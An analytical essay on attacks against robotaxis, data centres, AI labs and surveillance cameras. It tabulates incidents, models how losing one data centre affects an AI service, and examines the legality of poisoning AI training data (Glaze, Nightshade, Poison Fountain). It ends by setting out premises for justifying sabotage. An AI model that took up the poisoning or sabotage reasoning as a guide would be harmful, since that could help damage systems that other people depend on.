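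How much harm a mistake would do depends on what the car does next. Backing slowly away from someone on an empty street is unlikely to hurt anybody, but driving forward through a group of people could kill someone. The Watson case falls between these, because the road was empty but one man was holding the bumper and the attackers were climbing on the car. If the car had pulled away, it might have run one of them over. Cruise lost its permit over a car that dragged a person when it moved.

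Passengers could make the decision instead. Many robotaxis still have a steering wheel and pedals, and Fulop might have driven himself to safety. But people often take taxis because they are drunk, too young or otherwise unable to drive, and a frightened person may misjudge how much force is necessary. One reader of The Autopian asked what would happen if a thief stole a passenger's phone, got into the taxi and used the car as a weapon. Giving passengers a horn would be much safer. It wouldn't free the car, but it might have brought people in the Marina to their windows.

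Remote staff are better placed than software to tell a mugger from a tourist. Waymo says its support staff can watch live video during a trip in urgent situations, according to Police1, a news site for police officers. Remote operators already guide cars that get stuck, for instance at a broken traffic light, but Koopman says Waymo has maintained that they cannot drive the cars in the usual sense. He doubts that ordinary call-centre workers should, because it would probably be too late by the time they understood the situation. His objection is good for a shooting or a stabbing, but weaker for longer incidents such as Fulop's, which lasted six minutes, or Watson's, which lasted ten.

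Koopman thinks a small team of crisis specialists who could take full control of a car might work better. The company would then be responsible for what they did with the car, which he says the industry isn't ready to deal with. Remote control also creates a security risk. Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026) quotes US Senator Ed Markey's warning that hostile actors could take over remote operations abroad and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". An intruder in the support system could presumably do less harm at present, because the operators' own powers are so limited, but could use any power added for emergencies.

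The most defensible change is probably to let trained staff order a slow retreat when the cameras show a clear path and nobody is touching the car. This would have helped the woman whose harassers stood in front of her Waymo, provided there was room behind it. It might have got Fulop away sooner, but it probably wouldn't have helped Watson once the man had hold of the bumper. Helping a passenger in Watson's position would require someone to decide how much danger to an attacker is acceptable. The Autopian argues that the public should make that decision because companies have a profit motive.

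The strict rule is easiest to defend if attackers almost never harm passengers, and so far they mostly haven't. Gazetteer SF, apparently writing in late 2024, found no report of anyone violently assaulting or robbing a robotaxi passenger. Since then a gunman has shot and wounded two children in a Waymo in Santa Monica, but the police think he was targeting the children, with whom he had argued earlier that evening. Koopman expects such problems to grow with the fleets. An event that happens once in 100 million miles may never happen to a small test fleet, but at Waymo's current mileage it would happen about every six months.

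### How often people attack robotaxis

Nobody appears to have published a rate of attacks per mile or per trip. The table gives a rough minimum by counting the incidents above that happened after Waymo's cars began carrying the public without drivers. It also counts a series of four attacks in San Francisco and a single attack in East Hollywood, both of which led to arrests. It leaves out the Santa Monica shooting, because the passengers were the target, and the cone protests, because there is no reliable count of them.

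| Attack | Number | What is known of the motive |
|---|---|---|
| Chinatown fire, February 2024 | 1 | Unclear |
| San Francisco tyre slashings, June 2024 | 17 | Unclear; ordinary vehicles attacked too |
| Los Angeles crowd, January 2025 | 1 | Unknown |
| Los Angeles protests, June 2025 | 6 cars | Slogans against ICE |
| San Francisco, July and August 2025 | 4 | Unclear; the suspect yelled incoherently |
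| Fulop's car, January 2026 | 1 | Stated hostility to robots |
| Watson's car, May 2026 | 1 | Unknown |
| East Hollywood, July 2026 | 1 | Unknown |
| Denver eggings, from September 2026 | 30 | Possibly a driver's grievance |

These 62 attacks amount to about one for every 4.4 million driverless miles. Nineteen of them happened before Waymo passed 10 million paid rides in late May 2025, or about one for every half a million rides. The real rates must be higher, perhaps much higher, because the count includes only attacks that made the news. News outlets rarely cover graffiti or a kicked door, and Waymo reported fewer than a quarter of the Denver eggings to the police.

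An attacker openly objected to the technology in only one of the 62 cases. Police or prosecutors link 51 of the attacks to three people. This exaggerates the share committed by serial offenders, who attract more publicity, but there is still little evidence of a popular movement. The protesters with the clearest case against robotaxis stopped the cars with traffic cones, and the cars drove away afterwards.

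### The opponents' complaints and the harm from attacks

Later events have supported Safe Street Rebel's complaint about blocked streets. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymos stopped at intersections across the city. One passenger told Fortune (2025) that his car stopped in front of a busy crossing a minute from his destination, and that he thought it "just didn't know what to do." On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that the cars had blocked key streets and brought traffic to a standstill. Hoodline (2026) cites TechCrunch's finding that firefighters and other first responders sometimes have to move the cars themselves.

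However, a robotaxi immobilised with a traffic cone can block an ambulance just as a lost one can, which is the problem the protesters complain about. Burning a robotaxi is worse for public safety because the fire requires a crew to put it out and can produce toxic smoke. During the Los Angeles protests, the police warned that burning lithium-ion batteries release gases, including hydrogen fluoride, that endanger responders and people nearby. Nobody reported an injury from those fires.

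The complaint about jobs is reasonable too, because a robotaxi has no driver to pay. Axios' *Why Waymo could face roadblocks* (2026) cites research from the University of California, San Diego, on people's fears of losing work to the cars. It also reports that some city leaders in Boston and Seattle want to prohibit autonomous vehicles, while Washington and New York still require a human operator behind the wheel. These laws do far more for drivers than egging the cars does. The Denver man's attacks have cost Waymo about $2,000 in cleaning and interrupted service for some hours, but the company still adds millions of miles every week.

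The objection to cameras is harder to answer, because every robotaxi films the street and people on the pavement, unlike passengers, have not agreed to be filmed. Los Angeles police used a Waymo's video in a hit-and-run investigation. In Denver, city and state officials could not say whether the police would be able to use robotaxi footage, according to Government Technology. Alessandro Acquisti, who studies privacy at MIT, told Michigan Public (2026) that the danger would come if companies used their legal duties as a pretext for "blanket, indiscriminate accumulation of identifiable data". Waymo says it does not use facial recognition.

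Attacking robotaxis is a poor way to get rid of their cameras, because attacks give the company and the police a better reason to keep them. The cars recorded all 17 tyre slashings in San Francisco. Yet Watson could not obtain the video of the men who had trapped him, so the people being filmed benefit little from the cameras unless the company or the police choose to act.

In early 2025, the beeping of about 56 Waymos at charging stations in Santa Monica kept residents awake. Some of them blocked the entrances with cones, parked cars and their own bodies, which they called "stacking the Waymos". This was closer to a picket line than to machine-breaking. It hurt no passengers, and the company could easily understand what the residents wanted. Waymo called the police at least six times and sought a temporary restraining order against one protester, but the judge refused to grant it.

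The more violent attacks mainly harm people who had little to do with any of these complaints. Analysts put the price of each Waymo car at $150,000 to $200,000, so if five burned in Los Angeles, the company lost perhaps $750,000 to $1 million, which it can afford. Passengers are more vulnerable. A woman who takes a robotaxi home at night may have chosen it because she feels safer without a strange man driving, and an attack leaves her locked in the car with a strange man outside.

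### Waymo's crash record and the cost of delay

If robotaxis crash less than human drivers, keeping them off the road also leads to deaths and injuries. The main evidence comes from Waymo's own researchers. In a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues examined Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared these with an estimate for human drivers on similar roads in the same areas, based mostly on police-reported crashes. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

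These differences are too large to dismiss just because the company employs the researchers, especially as American regulators require it to report its crashes. But the comparison group includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars, so the study doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober professional in a new taxi, whose job the cars are taking. The study also predates several of the company's recent troubles. In 2026 Waymos drove into deeply flooded streets in San Antonio, and in May the company suspended its freeway service after problems in construction zones.

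The study's figures also wouldn't cover everything that worries opponents and passengers. An ambulance stuck behind a stalled robotaxi doesn't count as a Waymo crash, even if the patient dies. Watson's ten minutes probably wouldn't count either, because his car was standing still and did nothing wrong by the usual measure.

Still, on this evidence, serious crashes would probably increase in a city that banned Waymo. It is much less clear that the attacks have had this effect, since they have taken some cars out of service for only a few hours or days, and Waymo's mileage has kept growing. Frequent attacks could increase serious crashes if they led the company to avoid whole neighbourhoods or frightened passengers back into cars that crash more often.

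### Arrests and countermeasures

Waymo's most effective defence so far has been to withdraw its cars. After the fires of June 2025, it removed them from downtown Los Angeles. Before the next weekend's nationwide protests, it suspended service in a wider area that included Santa Monica and Beverly Hills, and temporarily grounded its fleets in San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. Withdrawal protects cars and passengers, but it leaves people who depend on the service without a ride and lets a small crowd in one city halt robotaxis in four others.

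Rajit Gadh, an engineering professor, expects companies to make such no-go zones and risk assessments standard, and to add heat and smell sensors and cooling equipment against fire (UCLA IoES's *Rajit Gadh for the The San Francisco Standard*). These measures would not free a car blocked by someone standing in front of it. Waymo also has human drivers who can go to a car in serious trouble and drive it away, but they probably could not have reached Fulop within six minutes.

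Waymo's cameras make it easier for the police to find attackers. In August 2025 San Francisco prosecutors charged Walker Reed Quinn with four counts of vandalism over four incidents, and asked the court to hold him until trial because of the risk to the public. In the last incident, he stamped on a windshield until it caved in while a passenger sat inside, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025). Los Angeles police arrested another man on suspicion of vandalism in July 2026, after a bystander filmed someone on top of a Waymo pulling devices from its roof, according to MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026).

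Vandalism charges depend on damage to the car. Denver's prosecutors declined to charge the egg-thrower because they saw no damage and therefore no crime, though they are still collecting evidence and looking for a legal way to stop him. Waymo thinks cleaning bills and lost service should count as damage. In San Francisco, the police treated the attack on Watson's car as mischief to property, although by his account he spent ten minutes in it expecting to die.

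## Attacks on data centres, AI laboratories and surveillance cameras

A working data centre is much harder to reach than a robotaxi because it usually has fences, guards and thick walls. In 2026 opponents who damaged property mostly chose easier targets, such as an office building, a construction site and cameras on roadside poles. No chatbot or image generator is known to have failed because of these attacks.

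### Montreal and Amsterdam

Late on 15 September 2026, vandals smashed several windows at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and sprayed graffiti on the building. Police think about ten people took part. Wilkins reports in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (2026) that one slogan read "burn the data centers" and that the group also damaged the building of an unnamed AI company nearby. The police described only broken windows and graffiti, although "ransack" in the title suggests that the vandals got inside.

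Police arrested a 25-year-old woman near the scene. No charges had been announced by the next morning, according to The Canadian Press' *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026), and the police later released her without conditions. The attack came hours before All In, a large AI conference that Mila had helped to organise. The timing and the slogan are the main evidence of the vandals' motives. The attack is hard to classify as sabotage of an AI system, because breaking office windows doesn't make any model work worse.

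Opponents who demonstrated outside the conference the next day gave fuller reasons, though there is no evidence that the vandals were among them. For *« On vit dans une dystopie »*, Maari (2026) spoke to a woman from Sherbrooke who objected to a huge data centre planned 600 metres from people's homes. She complained about the water and electricity it would use, the noise, and the use of AI in surveillance and in choosing military targets. A member of PauseAI, a group that warns about advanced AI, was worried by what recent whistleblowers had said. Some of the crowd chanted "burn down data centers".

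In June 2026, dozens of activists occupied and blocked a construction site in Amsterdam where Microsoft will lease a data centre. In July, members of Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for nonviolent civil disobedience, threw water balloons filled with paint and an acidic mixture at what appears to be the same project. *Climate Activists Pelt Microsoft Data Center With Balloons Full of Acid* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the group's claim that the liquid attacks concrete and makes steel rust faster. Extinction Rebellion said the developers were using a loophole in the rules against "hyperscalers", the largest data centres, and would take a gigantic amount of power in an area already short of it. It also accused AI of taking jobs and stealing content, according to ServerNews' *Экоактивисты забросали кислотными «бомбочками» строящийся ЦОД Microsoft в Нидерландах* (2026).

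It is unclear whether the balloons did any damage or whether anyone faces charges. If the liquid had weakened the concrete, the builders and, later, the staff would have been in most danger. The group reduced this risk by announcing what it had done, since the builders could then inspect the foundations.

The largest action came on 6 November. Although the mayor had banned the protest, activists used ladders to climb the fence around a Microsoft data centre construction site and cut a hole in it. Dagblad010's *Tientallen actievoerders op bouwplaats Microsoft-datacentrum* (2026) describes slogans on the concrete foundations and a banner reading "down with datacentre, fuck AI". Riot police used batons and pepper spray to control people at the fence.

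Police arrested 218 people and had released them all by the next day, according to Nieuws.nl's *Alle 218 demonstranten bij datacentrum weer vrij* (2026). Police accused protesters of forcing their way in, damaging property and carrying items probably stolen from the site. Hart van Nederland's *Alle 218 aangehouden demonstranten bij datacentrum weer vrij* (2026) reports that officers had stopped one group on its way to the protest for carrying tools for getting in. The data centre's representatives said they would file a criminal complaint, so prosecutions may follow.

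AI was only one of the grievances behind the occupation of a Microsoft data centre site in Amsterdam. In *Activists occupy site of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam*, Gore-Langton (2026) reports that the climate and justice group Geef Tegengas organised the protest and that pro-Palestinian activists occupied the site. Microsoft has acknowledged selling cloud services and software to the Israeli military. Activists who came because of those sales were opposing one of Microsoft's customers, and might have come even if the site had nothing to do with AI.

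### Flock's cameras

Flock Safety's cameras are much easier to reach than a data centre. They stand beside roads across the United States and log the licence plates of passing cars, so that police can later look up where a car has been. Officers can search records from far outside their own area. Whittaker (2026), in *Vigilantism comes for Flock*, reports that there are 135,000 or more of these cameras and that Flock uses AI to track people as they pass. The company has denied tracking people, but Whittaker cites reporting that its own training videos contradict this.

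*Flock cameras are getting mobbed* (Brown, 2026) describes people cutting down surveillance cameras with an electric saw in upstate New York, throwing paint on them in Oakland and ramming a truck into them in Idaho. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) reports that by August people had vandalised, blocked or removed cameras in dozens of states. In Crystal, Minnesota, Brady O'Rourke made a sign to hold up in front of one. This is a very mild form of sabotage, since it makes the system work worse only while the sign is held up and does not damage the camera.

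Opponents of the cameras object to being watched, and in particular to what the police might do with the records. Miller (2026), in *Map*, reports alarm over law enforcement's misuse of the cameras as well as over the vandalism. People who dislike chatbots can often avoid them, but drivers can't easily opt out of the cameras, because they need the roads and the law requires them to display a plate.

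Destroying a camera stops new records from that spot but doesn't delete the old ones. If vandals destroyed 1,000 cameras, more than 99% of the national network would still be working. The effect could be much larger in a town with only ten cameras, where each one lost is a tenth of the local coverage. Local taxpayers may have to pay for the replacement, and the loss also harms crime victims whose cases would have depended on the camera's records.

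Like the threshing machines of the 1830 Swing riots, these cameras are scattered and mostly unguarded, and the towns that use them can give them up. If the riots are a guide, the vandals should have most success where the council already doubts that its cameras are worth having.

### What happens when one site fails

A company that runs a large AI service usually keeps copies of its models in several data centres. Software sends each request to a site with free computers, so if one site fails, the others can take over its work. Whether users notice depends on how much spare capacity those sites have. Suppose there are n sites of equal size, each using a share u of its capacity. If one fails and demand stays the same, each remaining site has to carry a load of

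n × u / (n − 1)

If an attack shuts down one of a company's ten sites, each running at 80% of capacity, the load on the other nine rises to about 89%, and users may notice nothing. If the company has only three such sites, losing one would push the load on the other two to 120% of their capacity. They could handle only five-sixths of the requests, so the company would have to delay or refuse the rest, or switch users to a smaller model.

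Training is harder to move. It can require thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so losing the site stops the work. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, so they might lose only hours of progress if a copy survives elsewhere. But they would then have to find enough free chips at another site, which could take much longer.

The Amsterdam site wasn't running yet, so damage there could only delay capacity Microsoft planned to use later. Work on the project had evidently continued after the June and July actions, since activists climbed scaffolding and a crane there in November.

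Armies have done far more damage than activists. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's data centres, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Spare capacity that covers the loss of one site may not cover the loss of three at once. Much of Russian life also depends on Yandex's cloud services. Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, likewise warns that such attacks, which have also occurred in the Gulf, threaten everyday services as well as AI. Saboteurs who disabled a working data centre could therefore harm many people who never use a chatbot, while the chatbot kept running on servers elsewhere.

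### What lawful opponents have achieved

Most opponents of data centres use petitions, public meetings, lawsuits and votes. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects worth about $130 billion between January and March 2026, roughly matching the whole of 2025. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same three months, and the groups collected more than 235,000 signatures.

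Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, a company that does AI research and tests AI systems for weaknesses, according to Gizmodo's *75 data center projects were disrupted in the first quarter of 2026*. The company sells the full reports, so it has some interest in making the opposition look important. Data Center Watch later removed its first-quarter count of 833 opposition groups from its page and wrote only that the number had more than doubled. It counted 843 groups in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). An increase of 437 groups followed by one of ten suggests that part of the first increase may have come from better searching, though growth may also have slowed.

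*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports a separate count by Relae, in which community pushback stopped 16 projects in the third quarter, compared with seven in the same quarter of 2025. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and ended four more through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five.

| Period in 2026 | Source of the count | Projects | Value | What it includes |
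|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | Data Center Watch | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| April–June | Data Center Watch | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| July–September | Relae | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |

Relae leaves out projects that were only delayed, so the fall from 75 to 16 doesn't show that opposition is fading. The sums of money overstate the industry's losses because they are planned investment. A delayed project may still go ahead, and a developer turned away by one county may build in another.

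Opponents have also changed the rules for future projects. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of a ban. By late September, New York had launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres and Cleveland's council had approved a temporary pause, according to links in Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Unlike a smashed window, a single rule of this kind can affect projects that nobody has proposed yet.

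On this evidence, the lawful route has achieved far more. None of the attacks in Montreal or Amsterdam is reported to have stopped a project. The attacks can't explain the American successes of early 2026 either, because the attacks happened later and in other countries. But the comparison is not entirely fair to the saboteurs, because hundreds of groups took part in the lawful campaign, and lawful opposition works best before a developer has permission to build.

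Amsterdam imposed a moratorium on new data centres in 2025, but the American company Equinix had already submitted plans for one in the Zuidoost district (DutchNews.nl, 2026). A residents' campaigner said it would bring "zero benefits for the neighbourhood". The city attached conditions, such as using the waste heat to warm homes, which was a real concession but not what the residents wanted. Activists who think a project has avoided the rules may see sabotage as the only option left. So far, sabotage hasn't stopped the Microsoft project.

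Most lawful opponents also object mainly to data centres' use of electricity, water and land, and are not asking for an end to AI. A town might accept a data centre that had its own power supply. Money and better planning could settle many of these disputes, but wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the technology itself is a threat.

### Arrests at public meetings

Police have also arrested people who only protested. Wilkins (2026), in *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers*, counted at least 37 arrests connected with American data-centre protests by early August 2026. In another 12 cases, police stepped in to keep protesters or speakers away from officials. Those arrested included farmers, physics teachers and suburban parents.

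In May, Pablo Payan, a maintenance manager, went to a meeting in Hobart, Indiana, about a planned Amazon data centre. Police led him out after he refused to identify himself for the record before speaking. By his account, they arrested him for criminal trespass and disorderly conduct when he asked why he had to leave. Arrest seems a heavy penalty for refusing to give a name, though a council can reasonably ask speakers for theirs. Payan thought the arrest was meant to intimidate others.

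William Wilson, an independent photojournalist, told Maari that police pepper-sprayed him at the Montreal demonstration against All In, then kicked him and beat him with batons as he lay on the ground. He said he had repeatedly identified himself as a journalist. Maari saw photographs of his bruises and cuts.

### Violence against people

The attacks on the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in April 2026 were violence against a person, not sabotage, even if hostility to AI motivated them. Injuring Altman would not have made OpenAI's models work worse, and the company could have carried on under someone else. Anyone who attacks a home must also expect that people may be inside, including relatives and staff who have no say over AI.

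Threats against local officials raise the same concern. Gliha and Freeman (2026) report in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* that officials have faced threats as opposition to data centres has grown. These officials can often stop a project, so threatening them may also make it harder for opponents to work through local government, the approach that has worked best.

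Some experts in Combs (2026), *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, argue that the more extreme acts have a common cause: describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. This is plausible, since someone who believes that no vote or petition can change anything has less reason to stay within the law. Jacob Pirro, an environmental activist who came to the Montreal demonstration as a volunteer medic, said that nobody was listening and that things were going in the wrong direction. But many people share this frustration and harm nobody, so it can't by itself explain who turns to violence.

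Most of the property damage was done where people were unlikely to be hurt. Mila's attackers came shortly before midnight, nobody was working on the Amsterdam site on the day of the November occupation, and roadside cameras are unstaffed. This may be a matter of principle, as it seems to be for Extinction Rebellion, or just a way to avoid getting caught. Sabotage campaigns can also turn to violence against people. Luddites murdered the mill owner William Horsfall in 1812, soon after their defeat at Rawfolds. Better protection for data centres could similarly lead a few people to attack individuals instead, though one episode from two centuries ago is weak evidence.

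To show that property damage leads to violence, researchers would need to compare how often people who damaged property later attacked someone with how often opponents who had only protested did. News reports of a few attacks can't settle this. Nothing reported about Montreal or Amsterdam connects the people involved with an attack on a person. A chant about burning data centres is concerning because people work in them, but it is poor evidence that the person chanting intends to burn one.

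American law-enforcement agencies have nevertheless begun to warn of "anti-tech extremism". Wilkins thinks the label is far from fair to the people arrested at data-centre protests. A category that included both Payan and an attacker at Altman's door would do little to help predict violence, and it could expose many peaceful opponents to police monitoring.

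## What the law forbids and when sabotage can be justified

Courts judge sabotage mainly by what the saboteur did and intended, and seldom by whether the grievance was fair. An opponent of AI who sets fire to a data centre could go to prison for years, while someone with the same objection who alters her own drawings to disrupt AI training may have committed no crime.

### Damaging property and trapping people

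Ordinary property law covers most physical attacks. In England and Wales, the Criminal Damage Act 1971 makes it a crime to intentionally or recklessly damage another person's property without a lawful excuse. The maximum sentence is ten years, or life if the offender used fire. In California, vandalism can be a felony once the damage reaches $400, and a broken robotaxi sensor would easily cost more than that. American federal law sets a minimum sentence of five years for burning property used in interstate commerce, which could include a robotaxi or a data centre.

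A political motive rarely helps a defendant. A Bristol jury acquitted four people who had helped topple a statue of the slave trader Edward Colston, but the Court of Appeal ruled in 2022 that the right to protest does not normally excuse significant damage.

Property law gives passengers much less protection. Denver's prosecutors saw no crime in egging a robotaxi because they saw no damage. Someone who traps an occupied car could instead face a charge of false imprisonment, which in California means unlawfully violating another person's liberty. The defence might argue that the passenger could have got out and walked away. That argument would be reasonable if a traffic cone had stopped the car on an empty street, but much weaker if men were smashing the windows.

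### Interfering with a computer

The main American hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030. Its best-known provisions forbid getting into a computer without permission. Another applies to anyone who knowingly "causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damages a protected computer without authorization. Practically any machine connected to the internet is a protected computer. Damage includes impairing the integrity or availability of data, software or a whole system, so a person can commit this offence without breaking into anything.

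Protest can meet this definition. In 2009 an American construction union bombarded the home builder Pulte with thousands of calls and emails over the firing of a worker. Pulte complained that customers could not get through and staff could not use their email. In *Pulte Homes, Inc. v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a transmission causes damage if it weakens a sound computer system or makes it less usable. The union also had to have consciously intended to cause damage, and the judges thought the union's call for members to "fight back" suggested that it had. They allowed Pulte's claim to go ahead but did not decide whether the union had broken the law.

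Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, applied the CFAA to eight kinds of attack on machine-learning systems. They thought that poisoning a model's training data very likely counts as damage because it impairs the system's integrity, but that fooling a finished model with a misleading input probably doesn't because it leaves the model unchanged. On this view, a driver who fakes a location runs less risk under the CFAA than someone who corrupts training data. Two of the same researchers had earlier taken a broader view. Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, suggested that even putting stickers on a stop sign might count as transmitting code that damages a self-driving car.

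A first offence of intentional damage carries up to ten years in prison if it causes losses of at least $5,000 in a year, could impair somebody's medical care, or meets certain other conditions, and usually up to one year otherwise. The losses include what the victim spends on investigating and repairing the damage, so a company could reach $5,000 with a few days of its engineers' time, and could then also sue. Attempts are crimes too, so a saboteur whose data poisoning failed could still be prosecuted.

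British law depends less on the saboteur's purpose. Section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* covers anyone who does an act in relation to a computer that they know is unauthorised, and who either intends to impair a program or the reliability of data or is reckless about doing so. The maximum sentence is again ten years. A site owner who doesn't care whether her false text harms a model might therefore be reckless under British law without having the intent that American law requires.

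German law has an offence called "computer sabotage". In the English text in UNODC's *Section 303a-303b* (2019), it covers interfering with data processing that is of substantial importance to someone else, for instance by entering or transmitting data with the intention of causing damage. It also covers physically destroying a data-processing system, so a person who wrecks a server and a person who corrupts its data could face the same charge. The usual maximum sentence is five years if the victim is a business, but members of a gang that exists to commit computer sabotage can get up to ten.

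### When a crawler takes the picture uninvited

An AI developer gets an artist's altered picture by having its crawler request and copy the page from her website. She doesn't send the developer anything, which makes her position much better than the union's, though it may not settle the matter.

A prosecutor could argue that the artist caused the transmission by putting the picture where her web server would send it to any crawler. She could reply that the developer caused it by sending the crawler. An August 2026 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, an American appeals court, may help her a little. According to Techdirt, a technology policy site, the court held that when an AI agent gets into a computer, a person is doing the "accessing", although it can be hard to establish which person. If the same applies to crawlers, the developer accessed the artist's computer, not the other way round. That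 should protect her from a charge of unauthorised access, but the offence of causing damage doesn't require access.

Consent is a harder question. In the High Court case *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had used a program to flood his former employer with emails, most of which appeared to come from its human resources manager. His lawyer argued that a company with an email server consents to receiving email. The judges disagreed, comparing the server to a letter box, whose owner doesn't agree to have it choked with rubbish. Mr Justice Jack suggested asking what the company would have said if Lennon had asked for permission.

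A developer would surely refuse a picture if the artist announced that it was poisoned. But unlike the owner of a letter box, a developer goes out and collects the pictures, and one that takes millions without asking seems to accept some risk about what is in them. Lord Justice Keene, the other judge, also distinguished emails that are merely unwanted from those that overwhelm or harm the server. A single altered drawing is closer to an unwanted email, while a hidden and practically endless supply of false code is closer to Lennon's flood of emails.

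It is also unclear what the artist would have damaged. The Sixth Circuit described damage as weakening a sound computer system, but a model trained from scratch on poisoned pictures was never sound. A prosecutor would have an easier case if a company had made a working model worse by updating it with the pictures. The prosecutor could also argue that the poison had impaired the dataset. Even then, if hundreds of artists had posted poisoned pictures of dragons, it would be hard to show whose did the harm.

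The artist's purpose might decide the case. Someone who uses Glaze wants to stop others from copying her style, and would be happy if nobody trained on her pictures at all. Nightshade's users are more exposed legally, because the tool works by corrupting what a model learns. Poison Fountain's members are the most exposed, because they have declared a wish to "inflict damage" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*), which is close to admitting the conscious purpose that the Sixth Circuit required. The CFAA also covers conspiracy, so site owners who knowingly relay the project's material could be at risk.

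A notice telling crawlers to keep out would strengthen a site owner's defence. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025) argues that a reasonable person would respect such a notice, and that a crawler's operator who ignores it should be liable for negligence. But a warning doesn't make every trap lawful. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld damages for a thief wounded by a spring gun in an empty farmhouse, even though the owners had put up "no trespass" signs. The comparison matters mainly when poisoned data could hurt a model's users, since the model itself is not a person.

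Courts have given little guidance. In 2018 Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote that judges had had little reason to apply existing law to attacks on machine learning, and they asked when harmless inputs become malicious. Their 2020 analysis covered data that a customer submits to a service, but not data that a crawler collects. In April 2026 three researchers at Monash University in Australia wrote in Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* that the legal position of individual poisoners was still unclear. None of these works cites a case against someone who altered their own picture or page. Going by the wording of the statutes, using Glaze on one's own art is very unlikely to be a crime, but publishing false code to damage models could well be one.

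People who poison models for research have some protection. A 2022 Justice Department policy, quoted in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), directs federal prosecutors to decline cases of "good-faith security research". Protesters who want the damage to last could hardly rely on it.

### Contracts, strikes and slowdowns

Breaking a contract is usually not a crime, but a saboteur who does it can lose an account or a job. An artist has no contract with a developer just because its crawler visits her site. Drivers have one with the app they work for, and a customer who deliberately gives a chatbot false feedback has probably agreed to terms that forbid it. American courts once disagreed about whether breaking such terms could amount to hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the access rules of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrowly, so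 a person who is entitled to see information does not break them just by using it for a forbidden purpose.

Site owners can use contracts against developers too. *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Ropes & Gray, says that scraping is not inherently illegal in the United States but can lead to claims for breach of contract, copyright infringement or violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

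Labour law protects open strikes better than most other ways of putting pressure on an employer. American employees can generally stop work together over their working conditions, but they lose that protection if they stay on the job and deliberately work slowly or badly. An employer can therefore lawfully fire someone for what Flynn called the "withdrawal of efficiency". Office workers who openly walk out over a plan to copy their work with AI are in a stronger legal position than those who secretly hand in skill files with the useful detail left out.

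The right to strike has limits. In *Glacier Northwest v. Teamsters* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed a concrete company to sue a union whose drivers had walked off the job with wet concrete in their trucks, because the union had not taken reasonable precautions to protect the company's property. A labour dispute does not excuse damage to a computer either. The Sixth Circuit rejected the construction union's argument that labour law barred Pulte's claim under the CFAA.

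Most gig workers have weaker protection, because American labour law excludes independent contractors and competition law may treat them as rival businesses. In 1990 the Supreme Court found that defence lawyers in Washington, D.C., had illegally fixed prices when they jointly refused new court-appointed cases until the city paid more. A campaign such as #DeclineNow, whose members refuse orders below $7, could be challenged on the same grounds. But the law is not settled. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that jockeys in Puerto Rico could refuse to race for better pay even if they were independent contractors, because they were selling their labour.

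Oddly, the law may treat drivers who truthfully refuse bad offers more harshly than artists who mislead a crawler. The table summarises the main risks.

| Act | Main legal risk | What the outcome is likely to depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Burning a robotaxi or data centre | Arson | Proof of who did it |
| Trapping an occupied car | False imprisonment, or vandalism if there is damage | Whether the passenger could safely leave |
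| Publishing false code for crawlers | Computer misuse | Intent, and whether the developer consented |
| Using Glaze on one's own art | Probably none | Whether the artist meant to damage a model |
| Faking a driver's location | Suspension, and perhaps a fraud charge | The app's terms and any money gained |
| Declining low-paid orders together | Lost work, and perhaps a competition claim | Whether drivers count as employees |
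| Submitting a hollow skill file | Dismissal | The employment contract |

### The argument for sabotage

Some illegal acts are right, so the law can't settle whether sabotage is justified. The best argument for it has four premises:

1. The people who run an AI system are doing others a serious wrong.
2. Lawful ways of stopping them have failed.
3. Sabotage is likely to help.
4. The harm it does is proportionate and falls on those responsible.

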